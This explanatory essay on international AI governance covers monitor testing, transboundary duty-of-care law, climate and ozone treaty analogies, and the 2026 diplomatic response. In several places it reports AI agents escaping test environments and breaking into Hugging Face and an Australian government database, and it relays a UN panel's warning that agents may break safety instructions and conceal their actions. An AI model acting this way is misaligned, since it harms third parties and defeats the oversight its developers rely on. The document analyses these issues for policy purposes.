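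For rare harms, staff can add simulated harmful actions to the monitor's workload and count how many it catches. If it catches 285 out of 300, it probably catches between about 92 and 97 percent of actions of that kind. Simulations can only represent harms that somebody has thought of. OpenAI says it tests its monitoring system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current activity.

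Real use can reveal problems that no test covered. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to find unexpected misbehaviour from the way users respond to it, such as with a complaint or a puzzled question. This check is useful because it starts with a person's reaction, but it fails when an agent works alone for days or when users don't notice the harm.

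These replies avoid the need for an endless chain of AI monitors by having people compare a monitor's judgement, at enough points, with something they know, such as a labelled transcript, a simulated attack or a complaint. Such checks are a reasonable basis for trusting monitors with routine work, but a poor one for relying on them to catch a highly capable AI that is trying to avoid notice, because people have few genuine examples of this to test them on.

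The people who run these checks should not all work for the developer. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that embedded evaluators, like those Amodei called for, test AI companies' claims about monitoring. The evaluators would check whether monitors cover every internal use of a model, would detect agents running without permission, and can be trusted. Hobbhahn's organisation, Apollo Research, has announced a pilot with OpenAI. Evaluators can check coverage largely by comparing a list of the company's agents with a list of those it monitors. To judge whether a monitor can be trusted, they will need access to the model behind it and time to test it, and they may still get only a rough estimate.

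## How far the comparison with climate change holds

Embedded evaluators would work inside companies in a few countries, but the people they protect may live anywhere. Supporters of joint defence think the countries where AI companies operate have obligations to those people, and often explain why by comparing AI with climate change. The comparison involves three claims, any of which could be true without the others: that a country legally owes others some care about harm that leaves its territory, that governments can share one scientific account of the danger, and that each government is tempted to leave the others to reduce it.

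### From smelter smoke to greenhouse gases

In the 1920s and 1930s, a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, released sulphur dioxide that drifted into Washington State and damaged crops and trees. A private company owned the smelter, but the United States took its complaint to Canada, and the two governments agreed to let a tribunal decide. In 1938 the tribunal awarded the United States $78,000. In 1941 it ruled that no country may let anyone use its territory in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another country, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. It also set limits on the smelter's emissions that varied with the weather.

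In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out a broader version of this duty in its articles on preventing transboundary harm. The articles apply to hazardous activities that are otherwise legal. A government should require official approval before such an activity begins, have the risk assessed, tell the countries that might be harmed, and consult them about prevention. In an emergency it should warn them immediately. The risks covered include unlikely disasters as well as likely accidents. The articles never became a treaty, but lawyers often cite them as a guide to what states already owe each other.

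The duty is one of *due diligence*, which means a state must take reasonable care that activity on its territory does not seriously harm other states. A state that takes every appropriate precaution has met this duty even if an accident happens. The more dangerous the activity, the more care the state must take.

The International Court of Justice applied this duty to climate change in July 2025, in an advisory opinion that is not binding but carries great weight. All the judges agreed that states must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate, which includes regulating private companies. A government can't excuse itself on the grounds that every other country emits greenhouse gases too. But to get compensation, an injured state must still show a sufficiently direct and certain link between the breach and its loss.

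### Would the duty cover AI companies?

In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) treat technology executives' warnings about AI as a reason for urgent international legal work. Some of the law may already exist. According to *Governing AI Agents Globally*, a Just Security article based on work by the non-profit Partnership on AI, international law "arguably" imposes a duty of care on states that allow people to develop and deploy AI agents on their territory. The duty would cover harm to companies and individuals abroad, whether an agent malfunctioned or somebody misused it. No international court has yet applied it to an AI developer's home state.

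One obstacle is that the 2001 articles cover only harm that comes about through physical consequences. They would cover an engineered pathogen and might cover an AI agent that caused a blackout, but probably not an emptied bank account or a fabricated video. The International Court of Justice's 1949 ruling in the Corfu Channel case may help. The court found Albania responsible for mines that had damaged British warships in its waters, because Albania must have known about the mines and gave no warning. It relied on a general duty of states not to knowingly let others use their territory against the rights of other states. UN members have included a similar rule for computer networks in a list of voluntary norms, but governments disagree about whether it is also legally binding.

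A government is not usually responsible for what a private company's agents do. Due diligence partly avoids this problem, because it holds the government responsible for its own failure to take care. But the government must have been able to foresee the danger, and Just Security points out that an agent's actions may be unpredictable. This excuse became much weaker in 2026, after the Hugging Face breach and similar disclosures by Anthropic and Meta. A government can now hardly claim that it could not foresee an agent escaping from a test and breaking into another company. It could still claim this about a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has seen.

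Causation may be easier to show for AI than for climate change. When a storm floods a town, scientists have to estimate how much warming contributed to the storm, and then how much one country contributed to the warming. If an AI agent breaks into a bank, one company's system may have done all the damage, but the bank first has to find out whose agent it was. Hugging Face learned whose agent was responsible only when OpenAI came forward. If OpenAI had kept quiet, a foreign victim would have needed records held on American computers, and perhaps an American court to order their release.

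Assigning responsibility becomes harder still when several companies contribute to one product. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, imagines a Southeast Asian firm whose medical chatbot, built on an American open-weight model, gives patients false advice. The firm's responsibility is fairly clear, but the American developer's is unsettled. Due diligence is similarly uncertain, because a government can require tests before a company releases a model but has little control over what someone abroad does with a copy.

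Victims can also sue the company, but they are at a disadvantage because the developer has most of the evidence and few outsiders can explain why a model did what it did. Tran discusses reforms that would make courts presume a defect unless the company disproves it, or make the company pay regardless of fault. Treaties on nuclear accidents already make the operator of a power station liable without proof of negligence, so victims don't have to work out which supplier made the mistake, and public money may cover losses beyond what insurance can pay. Countries writing a similar treaty for AI would have to decide who counts as the operator. Tran doubts that governments have as good a reason to underwrite AI companies' risks as they had to underwrite vaccine makers', because vaccines more clearly benefit everyone.

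The home states could also refuse to appear in court. The Trail Smelter case went to arbitration because both governments agreed to it. Neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so an injured country would usually need their consent to bring a case. Both also have a veto on the UN Security Council. The duty is therefore less useful for winning damages than as a standard that governments can write into their own laws and injured countries can appeal to in negotiations.

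Climate law also offers little guidance on responding quickly. Tran sorts risks by how complex they are and how quickly people have to respond. Environmental damage and an AI-enabled attack on critical systems are both complex, but the attack would require a fast response, as a financial crisis does. Another Just Security article therefore proposes that national AI safety institutes, including China's, commit to sharing data within 24 to 48 hours whenever AI harm crosses a border. The Hugging Face intrusion lasted four days, so a warning within two days could have shortened a similar attack abroad if the developer knew by then that its agents were responsible. The rule would not have covered OpenAI's alert in June, because no harm had yet crossed a border.

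### Two scientific panels

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has assessed climate research for governments since 1988. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, created in August 2025, aims to do the same for AI, according to SpaceDaily. Both panels review existing research and do not make policy. They differ mainly in how much control governments have over them.

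The IPCC's member governments jointly decide the scope, outline and timeline of its reports, and a bureau of elected scientists oversees the work (Carbon Brief, *IPCC report timeline still undecided after ‘most difficult’ meeting in China*). Hundreds of scientists write the reports, and governments approve the main summaries line by line. The process is slow, but a government that has approved a sentence can't easily dismiss it later.

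The AI panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity. The UN chose them from more than 2,600 applicants, according to Arab News' *UN chief nominates 40 experts*. Governments confirmed them in the General Assembly, but the experts decide what to conclude. With so few members, each appointment matters more than it does at the IPCC. Bengio, one of the two co-chairs, has argued for years that AI could cause a catastrophe, so governments that disagree may find the panel easier to dismiss.

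The smaller panel is much faster than the IPCC. It published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the General Assembly confirmed its members. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven areas that the report covers, from the science of AI to child safety. The IPCC finished its last full assessment in 2023, and by April 2026 its members had failed at five meetings in a row to agree when to publish the next. According to Carbon Brief's *IPCC* (2026), many countries want the three main reports finished in 2028, in time for a global review of climate action. Others, including China, India and Saudi Arabia, argue that developing countries need more time to review the drafts.

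The AI panel would not remain useful if it worked at the IPCC's pace. The panel found that the complexity of the tasks AI can do is doubling every four to seven months, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). At that rate, AI would handle tasks three to eight times as complex by the next annual report. Even at the slower rate, the tasks would be more than 1,000 times as complex after six years.

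The panel therefore also publishes short briefs between reports. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (United Nations, 2026) summarises the first, which appeared on 21 September, ten weeks after the Hugging Face breach ended. The panel's default explanation for the breach is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. Its more serious concern is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. The panel warns that a local failure could spread across national borders, though it doesn't predict a severe loss of control.

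Climate scientists also have easier access to evidence, and no change in the AI panel's procedures would give it the same access. Anyone with the right instruments can measure carbon dioxide in the air, and research groups in rival countries get the same answer. Much of the evidence about frontier models belongs to the companies that build them, so the quality of any AI assessment is limited by what those companies disclose or let outsiders test.

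Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the panel's definition of AI avoids mentioning the people who develop and train it. The panel does say elsewhere in its report that decisions about design and deployment are the main drivers of harm, so the criticism is partly about emphasis. But the wording could matter if lawmakers copy it, because a law that imposes a duty of care has to specify who owes it.

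The panel's reports go to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Egriselda López of El Salvador, one of its co-chairs, told Kawamori in *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* that it is the UN's first platform for discussing how to govern AI. Unlike the annual climate conferences (COPs), where governments negotiate decisions under a treaty, the Dialogue has no treaty to carry out, so governments can take part without risking new obligations.

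### A framework convention for AI

An AI treaty could copy the structure of the climate treaties, which began with a *framework convention* in 1992. A framework convention sets out shared aims, creates institutions and regular meetings, and usually requires members to report on what they are doing. It leaves most of the hard commitments to later agreements, often called protocols. The climate convention led to the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement.

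In 2024, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposed a framework convention on global AI challenges. It would cover large-scale risks, sharing benefits, and deciding AI's long-term future. Governments could then add a protocol on, for example, emergency warnings without first agreeing on how to share computing power. The Council of Europe already has a framework convention on AI, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and excludes national defence.

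A framework convention suits a subject that changes quickly, because governments can add protocols as they learn more. It also lets them put off the difficult part indefinitely. Such a convention might add little to the declarations of 2026 except legal form, unless it set dates for the first protocols and let members adopt them even if some objected.

A proposal on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, calls instead for a treaty-based organisation and builds on an idea China put forward in July 2025. The organisation would harmonise safety standards, monitor compliance and help countries share technology. It would have more to do from the start, but governments would have to agree on its powers before it existed. Under either plan, states will accept firm commitments only if they expect to gain from them.

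### What a country gains by doing its share

Economists compare gains like these by whether the public good depends on everyone's total effort, the lowest effort or the best single effort, a distinction that follows Jack Hirshleifer's 1983 work. An example with ten identical countries shows the difference.

When protection depends on *total effort*, each unit of effort helps every country by the same amount. Suppose a country gives up 3 to provide a unit, and each of ten countries, including the provider, gains 1. The group gains 7 overall, but the provider loses 2. If all ten contribute a unit, each ends up with 7. A country that contributes nothing while the other nine contribute gets 9. Each country does better by 2 if it holds back, whatever the others do, but if they all hold back, they all get nothing. Cutting greenhouse gases is the standard example, because a tonne of carbon dioxide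 does the same harm wherever it comes from.

When protection depends on the *lowest effort*, each country's benefit might be 5 times the effort of the least careful one. A unit of effort still costs 3. If the other nine countries each provide one unit, the tenth gains 2 by doing the same and nothing by not contributing, so it has no reason to cheat. But if even one country does nothing, the other nine each lose 3.

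The difficulty here is trust. If a country thinks each of the other nine has a 95 percent chance of doing its share, independently of the rest, the chance that all nine will is 63 percent, and the country's expected gain from contributing is only about 0.15. If it thinks each has a 90 percent chance, it should expect to lose about 1 by contributing. Verification can therefore change what a country does even if nobody wants to cheat. If one country can't afford its unit, the other nine could split the cost of 3, paying about 0.33 each, and each would still gain 1.67.

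When protection depends on the *best single effort*, only one country has to succeed. If a tool costs 3 to build and is worth 1 to each of the ten countries, none would build it alone, but they could split the cost, each paying 0.3 for a net gain of 0.7. If the tool is worth 5 to one country, that country will build it on its own, and the others will benefit if it shares.

AI risks fall into all of these groups.

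| Protection depends on | Why a country may not do its share | Examples in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Its own benefit is smaller than its cost | Repairing many flaws in shared open-source software |
| Lowest effort | It doubts that the others will do theirs, or can't afford its own | Containing dangerous agents, protecting powerful models from theft |
| Best single effort | It hopes that someone else will pay | A reliable alignment method, a better AI monitor, a vaccine design |

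Some defences fall between the groups. The protection from screening DNA orders depends partly on the country that does least, because a terrorist can try to order from a country that doesn't screen. But screening elsewhere still has some value, because the terrorist has to find that supplier and get the package home. Other defences, such as installing a patch, are barely public goods, because they mainly protect whoever adopts them.

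The climate comparison is misleading if it suggests that countries always gain by leaving AI safety to others. For the failures that worry Bengio most, such as an agent escaping from a frontier laboratory, carelessness in one place could undo everyone else's work. Each country therefore wants the others to be careful and may be willing to take equal care itself.

A race can remove this willingness. Suppose a country can get ahead of its rivals by skipping its safety work. If the other nine do their share, it now gets only 2 by doing its own but 4 by skipping, while the others lose 3 each. If everyone skips, nobody gains a lead and they all get nothing, though each would have had 2 if they had all done the work. Whether containing dangerous AI is a problem of trust or of temptation depends on how much governments and companies think a lead is worth.

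### How AI differs from greenhouse gases

Every country emits greenhouse gases, and the United States and China together account for less than half of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. Frontier AI is far more concentrated. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired the Global Dialogue, told Kawamori that its developers are "basically concentrated in two countries". This makes trust easier to establish. In the example where protection depends on the lowest effort, a country facing nine others needs to be almost 95 percent sure of each one for contributing to be worthwhile. With only one other, 60 percent is enough.

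The concentration of frontier AI development in the United States and China also gives each country great influence over any agreement. If a medium-sized country leaves a climate treaty, the remaining members can still cut most of the world's emissions. But an agreement on frontier models without the United States or China would leave out many of the laboratories it was meant to cover. More countries will matter as powerful models become cheaper to build, so the advantage of needing only a few countries to agree may not last.

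Climate negotiators can measure emissions of different greenhouse gases in equivalent tonnes of carbon dioxide, but there is no agreed unit for measuring the danger from AI. Governments could limit the size of models or the computing power used to train them, but Puri found that the size needed for a given test score had fallen about tenfold in a year. If that continued for two years, a fixed limit on size would allow abilities that today require a model 100 times as large. Negotiators would have to keep revising the limit or regulate abilities directly, and they don't yet have a common test for those abilities.

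Armies want AI that can find targets, break into networks or plan operations, whereas carbon dioxide is only a by-product of the fuel they burn. Countries can share emissions figures without giving away much, but an inspection that showed a model was safe might also reveal what it could do in a war. The UN resolution that created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue limits both to non-military matters. This made them easier to accept but excluded military advantage, one of the main reasons countries race to develop AI.

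Countries and companies gain more directly from making AI safe than from cutting emissions. A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost and gets a small part of the benefit, apart from side benefits such as cleaner air. Requiring its AI laboratories to contain their agents protects the country's own companies first. OpenAI, for instance, was a victim of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Customers will also pay for a model that does what they ask. These rewards are weaker for preventing rare disasters than for everyday reliability, because the company responsible for a disaster would bear only a small part of the damage.

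### The collapse in Antalya

COP31, the 2026 climate conference, was a discouraging example for anyone who wants to copy the UN climate talks for AI. It opened in Antalya, Turkey, on 9 November and ended on 22 November, two days late. It was the first since 2009 to end without an overall agreement. Guterres said he was disappointed (allAfrica, 2026), speaking from Barbados, where he had come for the next day's summit on AI safety.

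The dispute was mainly about fossil fuels. According to European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026), a group of oil exporters led by Saudi Arabia, together with Russia, blocked any mention of them. More than 130 parties then refused a text that left out fossil fuels. The climate conferences decide by consensus, so a single country can stop an agreement, as The New Indian Express' *Climate deal collapses in chaotic end to COP31* (2026) notes.

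In *‘Antalya Pact’ at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the European Union instead. They write for the Third World Network, an advocacy group, and report that many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its weak provisions on money. The two accounts differ on how isolated each side was. In both, the consensus rule let a minority block what most of the others wanted.

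Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that delegates still adopted many smaller items. Outside the formal negotiations, about 80 countries signed up to a global target of getting 35 percent of final energy from electricity by 2035. *COP31 ends with no major deal* (Das, 2026) notes that the rejected agreement contained the same target. A coalition endorsed that target without the countries that had blocked the main deal.

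Whether such a coalition would work for AI depends on the type of risk. Eighty countries can reduce emissions by using more clean electricity even if Saudi Arabia does nothing, because the result depends on total effort. They could also pay for repairs to open-source software without waiting for anyone else. But if few of them had a frontier laboratory, their agreement on how to contain frontier agents would do little to reduce the danger.

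### The success of the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the more hopeful precedent. It controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once used in refrigerators and spray cans. Every UN member state has joined, countries have phased out nearly all the chemicals it originally covered, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

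Protecting the ozone layer and protecting the climate both depend on total effort, so the type of public good doesn't decide the outcome by itself. The costs and benefits of protecting the ozone layer were very different from those of protecting the climate. Skin cancer was a serious threat to Americans, and an official estimate put the benefits to the United States far above the costs even if it acted alone. A few chemical companies made most of the CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, was developing substitutes that it could sell. In the example of ten countries, if a substitute cut the cost of a unit from 3 to 0.5, each country would gain 0.5 by contributing, whatever the others did.

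The treaty also penalized countries that stayed out, because members restricted trade in the chemicals with them. Suppose a country still loses 2 overall by contributing, but an outsider loses 0.4 for each member that restricts trade with it. With four members, an outsider loses 1.6 and is better off staying out, but with six it loses 2.4 and should join. To avoid starting with too few members, the negotiators delayed the treaty's start until at least 11 countries, representing two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. Developing countries had extra time to comply, and a fund set up a few years later helped them pay for it.

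The Montreal Protocol also has a better decision rule than the climate talks in Antalya. A two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both richer and poorer members can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, and the change binds everyone. Members have nearly always reached consensus, but a country that objects knows the others could outvote it. An AI convention could adopt a similar rule for updating safety tests. Governments would have to accept it at the start, before knowing which votes they would lose.

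Cheating was also easy to detect. Members calculate their consumption of the chemicals as production plus imports minus exports, and independent scientists measure the gases in the air. In 2018, researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Measurements from South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions later fell. Air measurements from a neighbouring country can't reveal a secret AI training run.

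AI has some of the features that helped the Montreal Protocol succeed. Few companies develop frontier AI, and their home countries have much to gain from preventing accidents. Market access could serve the same purpose as the protocol's trade restrictions, as Macron and Mottley have suggested. But frontier developers earn their money from the capabilities that governments want to control, and they have no proven substitute that is equally capable and much safer. Bengio's Scientist AI is an attempt to build one. If it worked at a competitive price, companies might support strict rules for the same commercial reasons that DuPont did.

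## Do countries agree before a disaster or only after one?

Countries signed the Montreal Protocol before ozone loss had done most of the damage scientists feared. Supporters of joint defence want governments to act just as early on AI, but sceptics expect them to wait until after a disaster.

### Cooper's warning

Yvette Cooper, then Britain's foreign secretary, argued for early action in her essay *Britain's place in the new world order* (2026), which the think tank Chatham House published on 6 July. According to The Next Web's *UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' and calls for global rules* (2026), she wrote that countries had agreed on nuclear weapons only after seeing what one did to Hiroshima, and that they could not afford to wait for "an AI equivalent of Hiroshima". She wanted Britain to bring together countries including the United States and China, though she expected Washington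 to do less as a global referee. Three days after the essay appeared, OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face.

The nuclear comparison is more worrying than Cooper suggests, because agreement came slowly after Hiroshima. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan. The International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima. By then five countries had nuclear weapons. If AI followed the same course, countries would take many years to agree even after a disaster.

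### The Red Lines deadline

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* and launched it at the UN General Assembly. They use *red line* to mean a ban on a use or behaviour of AI that is too dangerous to allow under any circumstances. They asked governments to agree on such bans, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026.

The call now has more than 300 individual signatories, including Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Z.ai, whose model Hugging Face used in July, signed as an organisation. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, another signatory, gave the main reason for haste, which is that people have often learned about the dangers of a powerful technology by making mistakes with it, and they may not get the chance to learn that way with AI.

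The organisers left the choice of red lines to scientists and diplomats. Their examples include a ban on letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons and a ban on the uncontrolled release of agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure.

When the call came out, Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025) described the United States and China as unlikely to slow down to adopt red lines. That prediction has been right so far, and with less than four weeks left before the deadline, governments have not reached the kind of agreement the call requested. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still asking for one in September 2026 (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). The framework that Guterres requested in November would come about eleven months after the deadline even if countries finished it on time,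 and it would not be a treaty.

The closest thing to a new red line came from Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, who met in Shenzhen in November. They agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The two countries had already accepted this principle for nuclear weapons. Extending it to other military decisions that use AI could matter a great deal, but "involved" might mean that an officer makes the decision or only clicks to approve it.

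### What a delay costs

An example with invented numbers shows why it matters when countries start cooperating. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 3 percent a year, which makes the chance of at least one in ten years 26 percent. If countries cooperate and halve the yearly risk from the third year, the ten-year risk falls to about 17 percent. If they start in the eighth year, it falls only to about 23 percent, so the five-year delay loses nearly two-thirds of the benefit.

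If countries cooperate only after a catastrophe, the chance of a first one stays at 26 percent. Cooperation can then only make a second one less likely, which would help little if the first was the kind Harari fears.

An early agreement can be much weaker than a late one and still be worth as much. In the example, cutting the yearly risk by a fifth starting in the third year does slightly more good than halving it starting in the eighth. Governments therefore don't need to know exactly what to do before they start.

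However, the comparison assumes that a weak early agreement doesn't prevent or delay a better one. Suppose the early agreement achieves nothing, but governments believe they have dealt with the problem and don't return to it until the eleventh year. The ten-year risk is then 26 percent again, and they would have done better to wait for the agreement in the eighth year.

### Five earlier agreements

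Governments have sometimes acted before a disaster and sometimes after one. The table gives three cases in which a shock came first and two in which governments acted without one.

| Agreement | Early warning | Delay | What countries agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accident conventions, 1986 | The reactor accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 | Seven years from the warning, five months from Chernobyl | To notify countries that fallout might reach, and to help in an emergency |
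| Moscow–Washington hotline, 1963 | Proposals for a direct line before the Cuban missile crisis | Eight months from the crisis | To set up a direct link for written messages |
| International Health Regulations, 2005 | Health ministers' decision in 1995 that the old rules needed revision | Ten years from the decision, two from the SARS epidemic | To report any health emergency that might spread abroad |
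| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, 1985 | Research in 1974 showing that CFCs could destroy ozone | Eleven years | To study the problem and share information |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | A British proposal for a separate treaty in 1968 | Less than four years | To ban the development and possession of biological weapons |

Chernobyl is the best example of a disaster leading to fast action. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union said nothing in public until two days later, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. That September, countries adopted two conventions, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on emergency assistance. They could move quickly partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had written voluntary guidelines on the same subjects after Three Mile Island. Governments had been unwilling to make those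 guidelines binding, but diplomats in 1986 could use them as a starting text.

Even after the Chernobyl disaster frightened much of Europe, countries found it far easier to agree to tell their neighbours about an accident than to agree on preventing one. The 1986 conventions did not require safer reactors. Countries adopted a convention on nuclear safety only in 1994, and it relies mainly on governments reviewing each other's reports.

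Countries don't always need a disaster before they agree. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline after a near miss. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Americans took almost twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Both governments could see that a delay like that could have started a war, and a telegraph line cost little and gave neither an advantage.

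Countries began revising the health regulations before a disaster but finished only after one. The World Health Assembly asked for new rules in 1995, but the work went slowly until 2003, when SARS, a severe lung disease, spread from China to more than two dozen countries and killed nearly 800 people. The earlier work still helped, because governments could finish a revision already under way.

The Vienna Convention is good evidence that countries can act before a disaster. They signed it two months before British scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica. But the convention set no limits on CFCs. Countries agreed to those two years later in the Montreal Protocol, after the hole had made the danger much harder to ignore.

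The Biological Weapons Convention went further and banned a whole class of weapons. Some harm had come before the ban, since Japan had used such weapons in China during the Second World War. The United States had already given up its own biological weapons in 1969, so the ban required little more of it. The convention provided for no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it while secretly expanding its weapons programme. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed the deaths on bad meat.

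These cases suggest that countries can agree before a disaster when the agreement asks little of them, or when they can't check whether others are complying. In 1972 they made an ambitious promise without inspections, and in 1985 they made a modest one that they later made much stronger. A shock can speed up agreement, especially when a draft already exists.

Five cases can't show how often warnings or disasters lead to agreements, because all five ended in one. If governments had received 50 serious warnings and acted on only these five, the table would look the same. The table also leaves out disasters that led to agreement slowly. The World Health Assembly adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, more than five years after COVID-19 began to spread, and left some of the hardest questions for later.

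The choice of cases can also make governments look worse at acting early than they are. People remember Chernobyl, but few remember that countries banned nuclear weapons in orbit in 1967, before anyone had put one there. When an early agreement works, no disaster draws attention to it, and nobody can be sure it prevented one.

### Rules for the wrong danger

Governments that act early may not know what to guard against, a problem the timing example mostly leaves out. The *Collingridge dilemma*, named after the British scholar David Collingridge, is that a technology is easiest to change when it is new, before people know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it may be too widespread to change.

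In his essay of June 2026, Amodei used the dilemma to explain why Anthropic had not asked for stricter laws sooner. In 2023 and 2024 the company already thought AI might one day help make biological weapons or act dangerously by itself, but it did not know what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. A law written then might have created a lot of useless paperwork and missed the most important dangers.

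Anthropic therefore preferred transparency rules, under which developers disclose their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents. Lawmakers could later use this evidence to write more precise laws. Anthropic supported such bills in California, New York and Illinois. These rules also cost AI companies much less than binding ones, so Anthropic had a commercial as well as a principled reason to favor them.

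By June, Amodei thought the risks had become clear enough for mandatory testing. His main evidence was that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws, an ability Anthropic had discovered by testing the model. This supports the case for early action, because testing can show governments a danger before an attack does. But Amodei also worried that governments' first steps were at least a year behind the technology. Waiting for better evidence had used up time, as the dilemma predicts.

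Rules written after a disaster can miss the next danger. Before 2005, the international health rules required countries to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever, which had caused terrible epidemics. New diseases such as SARS were not on the list, so a government could hide an outbreak of one for weeks without breaking the rules.

The revised rules solved much of this problem by dropping the short list as the main test. A government now has to consider questions such as whether an event is serious or unusual and whether it could spread to other countries. If it finds a possible international emergency, it must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours. The rule can therefore apply to a disease that was unknown when countries agreed to it.

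An AI agreement could work the same way. Governments could promise to report any serious incident in which an AI system gets out of its test environment or enters someone else's computers, whatever the cause. They could also pay for independent testing teams and give them a secure way to share results. These measures would help against criminals, agents that ignore their instructions, and probably dangers nobody has thought of.

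Testing is less flexible than notification because each test looks for a specific danger. A team that has spent three years testing whether models can help make a virus may have no test ready when a different danger appears. But it will have trained staff and access to the models, so it can write a new test much faster than a government starting from nothing.

These measures don't stop anyone from building a dangerous system. Supporters of a pause or a ban could reasonably object that countries will get very good at reporting incidents and still fail to prevent a catastrophic one. Even so, a government that wants firmer limits later will need the same evidence to decide where to set them and the same testing teams to check that they are followed.

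### Did the incidents of 2026 work as a warning?

The Hugging Face breach became public in July, but the strongest political reaction came in September. On 9 September a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. His post accusing both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives had 170 million views within days. Amodei soon called for a slower pace, and Barack Obama urged Democrats to focus on the risks of AI.

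The public learned later that month that tens of thousands of AI security incidents were under investigation. The number is alarming, though many of the incidents may prove minor. It looked like a sudden jump partly because people had heard of so few incidents before.

On 23 September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. OpenAI said this had happened in June, while it was training and testing a model, and that it had found no evidence that individual records were involved, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Unlike the Hugging Face breach, this incident crossed a border, so it is better evidence that agents acting without instructions can cause trouble abroad. It also happened first, so if OpenAI had noticed it at the time and told other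 companies, they would have had a few weeks' warning.

It is hard to tell how much of the reaction was due to the incidents. Smith (2026) points out in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* that other researchers had resigned with similar warnings and received much less attention. Smith suggests that the difference may have been the Hugging Face attack, AI's solution of a famous mathematical problem the day before Coxon's post, or a general sense that AI had become much more capable.

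AI came up in 128 of 194 speeches at the General Assembly, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control.

Governments also took some action within three months of learning about the Hugging Face breach. More than twenty signed the Call for Control, which refers to recent AI break-ins. That reference is the clearest sign that the incidents had an effect. Trump signed a voluntary accord with the largest American AI companies.

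The most surprising step was an agreement between the United States and China. On 22 September, Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). Three days later, the White House announced that he and Xi had agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two governments also agreed to speed up work on communication in military crises (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

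The incidents therefore seem to have led governments to act, but mostly by promising to talk and to alert each other, which is the kind of measure that was also easiest to agree on in 1963 and 1986. None of these agreements requires a company to stop a dangerous test, lets inspectors into a laboratory, or limits how capable a system developers may build. The American bill to ban superintelligence has not become law. The near misses of 2026 may have been too mild to produce anything stronger, though even after Chernobyl a nuclear safety treaty took eight years.

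The new channel is also much less clearly defined than the hotline it resembles. The 1963 agreement had an annex that specified the cable route and the equipment, and the line was working ten weeks after the two governments signed. By mid-November 2026, more than seven weeks after the announcement, neither government had said publicly who would staff the AI channel, which incidents would count, or what should happen after an alert. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), they also used different names for its subject: the White House wrote of "SI incidents", for "super intelligence", and the Chinese government of "AI incidents".

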